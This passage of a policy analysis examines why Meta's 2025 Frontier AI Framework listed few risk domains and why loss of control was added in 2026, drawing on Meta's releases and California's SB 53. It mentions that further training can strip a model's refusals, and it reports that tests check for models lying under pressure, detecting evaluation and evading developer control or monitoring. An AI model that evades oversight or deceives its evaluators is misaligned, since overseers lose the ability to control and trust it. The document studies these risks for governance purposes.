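Before anyone could judge whether persuasion deserves a binding threshold, Meta would have to say what scale of political harm counts as catastrophic, as OpenAI did for deaths and economic losses. Researchers would then need field experiments in which people encounter AI persuasion in ordinary use, can ignore it, and also hear opposing arguments. The experiments should measure behavior, such as whether people vote, and follow participants for months. If the effects nearly vanished under these conditions, Meta's omission would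 look sound. If a model could still move large numbers of people cheaply, and the effects outlasted attempts to correct them, the case for including persuasion in the Framework would be stronger than the case for including automated scams.

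## Whether plans to release model weights narrowed the list

Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and when it wrote the 2025 Framework it expected to keep doing so. A company with such plans might prefer fewer rules that could block a release. This explanation is an inference, because no Meta document found so far says that open release determined the risk domains.

Plans to release model weights could have narrowed the list in two ways. The *veto explanation* is that Meta deliberately kept the list short so that fewer test results could block a release. The *outsider explanation*, which assumes no such motive, is that Meta expected outsiders to download its models, so it focused on what they might do with the models and gave little thought to dangers that don't involve outsiders.

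### Meta's attachment to open release

In its announcement of the 2025 Framework, Meta defended open source before describing the Framework, writing that open-sourcing AI was "not optional" if America was to keep its lead in technology. In the Framework, Meta said it intended to continue releasing models openly. It counted this as a safety benefit because outside researchers could examine the models and improve Meta's estimates of risk. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* contrasted the new rules with Mark Zuckerberg's well-publicised intention to make artificial general intelligence openly available to all.

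Open release clearly mattered to Meta, but that does not show that it affected the list of risks. Meta published the announcement two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, and the opening reads as an appeal to the US government. Meta would probably have defended open models at the start of any policy document that month.

Zuckerberg's earlier open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), fits the outsider explanation better. In it he separated unintentional harms from intentional ones, and he put the risk that models might copy themselves or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment in the first group. He argued that open models should be safer in this respect because more people can scrutinise them. Someone who believed that would naturally aim the safety rules for open models at misuse.

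### Why a high rating costs more for an open model

Under the 2025 rules, Meta would not release a high-risk model externally and would try to reduce its risk to moderate. Reducing the risk is much easier for a model that stays on Meta's computers.

| Safeguard | Model in Meta's own product | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works unless a user finds a way around it | Anyone can weaken it with further training |
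| Filtering requests and answers | Meta runs the filters | Users can leave them out |
| Blocking certain places or people | Meta can refuse access | Copies can travel anywhere |
| Watching for misuse | Meta can read the signs and close accounts | Meta cannot see what people do on their own machines |
| Withdrawing the model | Meta can switch it off | Existing copies keep working |

The last two rows describe what has already happened to Muse Spark Open, one of Meta's newer models. The software company Unsloth offers a converted copy on its page *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, with instructions for running it on the user's own computer. Meta knew in 2025 that open models are hard to monitor after release, and it listed better monitoring as a subject for research.

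A high risk rating usually means more work on safeguards for a closed product, but it may mean that an open model isn't released at all. Each extra domain makes that outcome more likely, including by mistake. As an invented example, suppose the tests in each domain have a 10% chance of wrongly rating a safe model as high risk, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 19% with two domains (1 − 0.9²) and 47% with six (1 − 0.9⁶).

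This gives Meta a possible motive for narrowing the list, but in early 2025 the motive was weak for the risks that critics most wanted covered. Models were still poor researchers, so a threshold for AI research automation would have been unlikely to block a Llama release soon. Meta also let its own experts and executives decide what counted as high risk, and they could have set the threshold for a new domain well above the capabilities of any model the company was about to release.

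### Dangers that need no download

The outsider explanation rests on the fact that every 2025 threat scenario involves a human attacker. Withholding a model protects against such attackers, but does much less about a model that evades monitoring inside the company. Meta drew this distinction itself in 2026, when it wrote that cyber and chemical-biological catastrophes were more likely to come from adversaries using a deployed model, while loss of control might be about as likely with any deployment, including internal use.

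This would explain why Meta left out autonomous AI and AI research automation, but not why it left out nuclear weapons and covert propaganda campaigns. People who wanted help with either of those would be outsiders misusing a model, and published weights would suit a propagandist well.

Meta's strictest rule in 2025 was to stop development, so the company was thinking about more than downloads. A focus on outsiders could therefore explain only which risks Meta emphasized. Meta had rules for what happened inside the company, but the scenarios that triggered them were all about misuse.

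### The domains that Meta kept

The best evidence against the idea that Meta narrowed the list to protect open releases is that it kept the two domains most likely to stop one. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the standard worries about published weights, and Meta would have had most reason to drop biology. In 2026, Muse Spark was indeed rated high on chemical and biological risk before safeguards, but moderate or lower on loss of control.

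A defender of the veto explanation could answer that Meta had to include these two domains and left out only the optional ones. The governments at Seoul had used chemical and biological weapons as their example of a severe risk, so a framework without them would have looked absurd. This may be so, but the explanation would then fit almost any list that included biology and cyber, which makes it very hard to test.

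Developers with closed models also shortened their lists. OpenAI, which kept its strongest models closed, stopped tracking nuclear weapons and persuasion two months after Meta published its framework. So a company can leave out both risks without planning to publish weights. But OpenAI had borrowed from Meta's criteria, and it kept research automation on its list.

The evidence from other companies that publish weights is mixed. G42, whose list was about as short as Meta's, has released open-weight Arabic language models. Google publishes the Gemma models and had a much longer list than Meta in February 2025. But Google keeps its most capable models closed, so its thresholds for research automation and deception were unlikely to block Gemma releases. Meta was unusual in planning to publish models at or near the frontier, so there are few companies to compare it with.

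Meta's stated criteria may be enough to explain the short list, whether or not the company planned to release weights. They explain fairly well why the framework omits persuasion, and a method that starts from outcomes tends to place research automation under other headings. The Frontier Model Forum, most of whose members keep their best models closed, used similar criteria to explain why frameworks cover some risks and not others. A company could therefore arrive at criteria like Meta's for reasons unrelated to releasing weights.

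One of Meta's criteria, that a catastrophe's effects be immediate or impossible to remedy, should have lengthened the list for a company that planned open releases. A developer can cut off a slow propaganda campaign's access to a closed model, but not to a model running on the campaign's own computers. Open release makes some gradual harms harder to remedy, and so more likely to meet the criterion. Meta did not draw this conclusion in the Framework.

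The table compares the explanations with the choices Meta made.

| Meta's choice in 2025 | Veto explanation | Outsider explanation | Stated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include cyber and chemical-biological risk | Surprising, unless Meta felt it had no choice | Expected | Expected |
| Omit autonomous AI | Expected | Expected | Arguable, because testers could simulate only parts of the route |
| Omit AI research automation | Expected | Expected | Expected, if Meta treats it as a route to other harms |
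| Omit persuasion | Expected | Surprising | Mostly expected |
| Omit nuclear weapons | Expected, though the veto would rarely apply | Surprising | Arguable, because secrecy limits testing |

The veto explanation fits all four omissions, but it would fit any omission. The outsider explanation makes more specific predictions, and two of the four omissions match them. On this evidence, plans for open release probably influenced how Meta imagined catastrophes, but there is little reason to think Meta removed domains from a longer list to protect its releases.

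A lack of outside pressure also helps to explain the short list. The Seoul commitments named no risks, and in February 2025 no American law required developers to cover particular ones, so Meta could choose a narrow list without breaking a rule. President Biden's executive order on AI had defined the models of concern partly by their potential to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, two weeks before Meta published its framework. But the order had not required Meta to write a framework, so revoking it did not free the company from any duty to cover a particular domain.

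### Testing a model for the way people will get it

Meta's plans for releasing a model affect how the company tests it, whether or not they narrowed the list. In 2025 Meta wrote that its risk assessment took account of whether a model was for internal use, limited release or full release. The company gave few details about how the tests would differ.

The 2026 Framework is more specific, distinguishing five kinds of deployment: internal use, access for a few vetted outsiders, a trial with a small percentage of product users, wide release in products without releasing the weights, and release of the weights. Cyber tests become more demanding as users gain more control over the model.

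| Planned deployment | What Meta tests for cyber capability |
|---|---|
| Internal use and continued development | The base model |
| Meta's own apps, or an API (a service that lets other companies' software send requests to the model) | The model with added software and tools |
| Published weights, or an API that lets customers train the model further | All of the above, and the model after additional training |

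The extra training matters because a model may have a weakness that its users can fix. Suppose a model writes good attack code but often stops halfway through an attack. Someone with the weights could fix this by training it on a few thousand completed attacks, so Meta's testers have to try similar training before release. For any model whose weights it may publish, Meta promises to train it in the relevant domain to estimate the most it could do.

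Meta also evaluates safeguards according to how a model will be released. For a closed model, it assumes an attacker who can send requests and use the best known tricks for getting past refusals. For an open model, it also assumes the attacker can change the model's behaviour by continuing its training. A few hours of further training may remove refusals that hold up against clever prompts, so a result for the closed version of a model is weak evidence about the safety of an open version. Meta accepts this, and gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example of a change that would require an updated report.

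A risk rating therefore depends on both the model and its planned deployment. The same weights could be moderate risk inside an app and high risk if released for download.

For the loss-of-control tests, however, Meta describes the same checkpoints for every type of deployment, which is consistent with its view that the risk is similar across them. But some of these tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as how often it lies under pressure, and people who download the weights can change those tendencies by retraining the model. A good honesty score for the original model is therefore weak evidence that retrained copies will be honest. Meta's general promise to consider attackers who retrain a model may cover this problem, but Meta gives no example of an honesty or sabotage test on a retrained model.

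### Meta's releases since 2025

The list grew roughly when Meta began to close its models, as one might expect if open release had narrowed the 2025 list.

In April 2024, before the Framework existed, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not open-source a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible. He was more cautious in his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which said that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he also raised a commercial concern, wondering whether sharing very large models mainly helped competitors.

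The Muse models show how the policy worked in practice.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Published under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | 15 October | Published under Meta's own licence, with limited commercial terms |

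Meta published the longer list on 7 April and launched Muse Spark, a closed model, the next day. The timing fits the theory that closing the models made a longer list easier to accept. It also fits several other explanations, because Meta changed its leaders, technology and legal position in the same period.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Both reasons are vague, and "security" could mean preventing misuse or protecting Meta's technology from rivals. Wang did not say that a threshold in the Framework had kept a model closed.

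**Muse Glimmer** was a version of Muse Spark with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. It shows how Meta can publish a model without sending it through the full frontier process. Under the 2026 definition, a model counts as frontier if, in the covered domains, it is likely to surpass Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or to match a model that Meta has already found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. A model also counts if Meta used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.

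Glimmer's size alone puts it far below the computing threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 550 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, and developers typically train on tens of trillions. As a smaller derivative of Muse Spark, Glimmer should also be less capable. That makes the exclusion reasonable, but it depends on Meta's estimate of the smaller model's abilities, and small models can be strong in one narrow field.

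The release of Muse Spark Open is the most informative of the five. Meta published the 816-billion-parameter model while the longer list was in force. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said that it had given the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model had met the thresholds for release. Including loss of control on the list evidently did not prevent Meta from publishing a strong model.

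That is only moderate evidence against the veto explanation. In April, Meta had softened the consequences of a high rating, so the longer list came with weaker rules. The earlier Muse Spark models had also all scored moderate or lower for loss of control, so the new domain has not yet kept Meta from releasing any model it wanted to.

The harder question is how the model passed on chemical and biological risk. Muse Spark 1.1, the version before it, had been high risk there without safeguards. If version 1.2 was at least as capable, Meta needed safeguards that would hold up against someone who could retrain the model, or else a finding that the model would not be a material factor in an attack. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) advertises support for exactly this kind of retraining, including reinforcement learning. (PyTorch is the software that many developers use to train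 models.)

In its announcement, Meta reported "strong safeguards" but gave no figures, leaving them to the model card and a full evaluation report that it promised to publish soon. The most important figure is how often the model answers dangerous questions after someone has tried to train it not to refuse. Meta also used a new name for its rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, but did not say in the announcement whether any threshold had changed.

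Meta could argue that releasing Muse Spark Open added little marginal risk because stronger open models already existed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the best American open model by some margin but still behind the leading Chinese ones.

Three days earlier, Meta had launched a more capable model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed, offering access through its API and its coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). On launch day, the company had not said whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Nine days later, Kitson reported that Meta wanted to keep the model proprietary. In September, Meta had also been undecided about publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, but still planned to publish those of version 1.2, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer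 to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

By October, then, Meta was keeping its best model closed and publishing the weights of one a step or two behind. Under this arrangement, Meta has less reason to avoid a long list of risks, because a high rating on the newest model no longer puts a planned open release in doubt. Meta also earns money from the newest model this way, which would be reason enough for the arrangement.

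Zuckerberg's public argument for openness hardly changed. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August, he called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) presented the essay as a case for open source. Kitson pointed out that Wang's policy fit poorly with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Zuckerberg's stated views are therefore a poor guide to what Meta will publish.

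### Why the list grew in 2026

In the 2026 Framework, Meta promises to justify each update in the change log. The log for April lists the addition of loss of control but gives no reason for it. There are four main possible reasons besides the move to closed models.

The first possible explanation for the change is that Meta was building more capable systems. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes a model that can use tools and coordinate several agents, and Meta wrote the same day that safety mattered more than ever as its AI became more capable and personalised. Agents that work with little supervision make loss of control easier to take seriously. But Muse Spark scored well below the level at which Meta would worry, and Meta had always said that it could list an outcome before its models could cause it. Greater capability makes the change sensible but does not explain why Meta made it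 in April 2026 rather than a year earlier.

New leadership is a more plausible explanation. Meta reorganised its AI work around superintelligence in June 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, attribute the reorganisation to the poor reception of Llama 4 and describe Meta's $14.3 billion investment in the data company Scale AI as a way to hire Wang and the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Labs. Yann LeCun, who had called the fear of losing control of AI preposterous, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving.

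The Framework shows some signs of the new team's influence. It makes the chief AI officer responsible for assigning risk levels, and one of its example thresholds uses MASK, an honesty test developed by researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. People who had built tests for deception were presumably more willing to write a risk domain that depended on such tests.

The third candidate is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of conduct that count, and these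 closely match what Meta added between its two texts.

| Danger in SB 53 | 2025 Framework | 2026 Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Expert-level help with nuclear or radiological weapons | Absent | Listed as emerging |
| A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Covered | Covered |
| Other conduct without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | Absent, apart from scams | Physical autonomy listed as emerging; extortion added to the scam outcome |
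| Evading the control of the developer or user | Absent | Covered by the loss-of-control domain |

Meta's new computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, is also almost the same as SB 53's. In its example of a drone attack, Meta uses the law's phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law also requires developers to review their frameworks every year, protect whistleblowers and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and Meta added commitments on all three in April.

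So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and Meta's lawyers very probably worked from the statute. Still, a company can add a risk because it has come to believe in it and then borrow the legal wording. The new domain also includes things the law does not require, such as testing whether a model can detect that it is being evaluated and treating a failure of monitoring as a catastrophic outcome. Those choices look more like the work of specialists.

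The last candidate is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document based mainly on the Code's third draft, is an early guide to what the Code would require. It covers four risks that the final Code kept: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

Meta refused to sign the Code but was still subject to the EU's AI Act, because the Code is only one way of showing compliance. Kitson notes that the European Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Publishing weights does little to avoid the Act's requirements. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but as Constantin explained in September, the exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk. Meta therefore had some reason to cover the Code's risks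 even without signing.

The 2026 list suggests that California mattered more than Europe. Harmful manipulation is in the European Code but not in SB 53, and Meta did not add it, even as an emerging risk. OpenAI did add it when it wrote a framework to satisfy both sets of rules.

SB 53 is the best single explanation for which subjects Meta added, and the new staff probably explain much of how it wrote the loss-of-control domain. The Californian law applies to both open and closed models, so Meta would have had to revise its framework in 2026 even if it had published the weights of Muse Spark. The list's growth as Meta moved to closed models is therefore poor evidence that open release had kept it short.

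Better evidence would have to come from inside Meta. The most useful would be a record of the outcomes that its 2024 threat-modelling workshops proposed and rejected, with the reasons people gave at the time. If loss of control never came up, the outsider explanation would become more likely. If someone proposed it and a manager objected that it might block a Llama release, the veto explanation would be right. A future release could also help, since Meta has not yet had to decide whether to publish a model that it rated high for loss of control.
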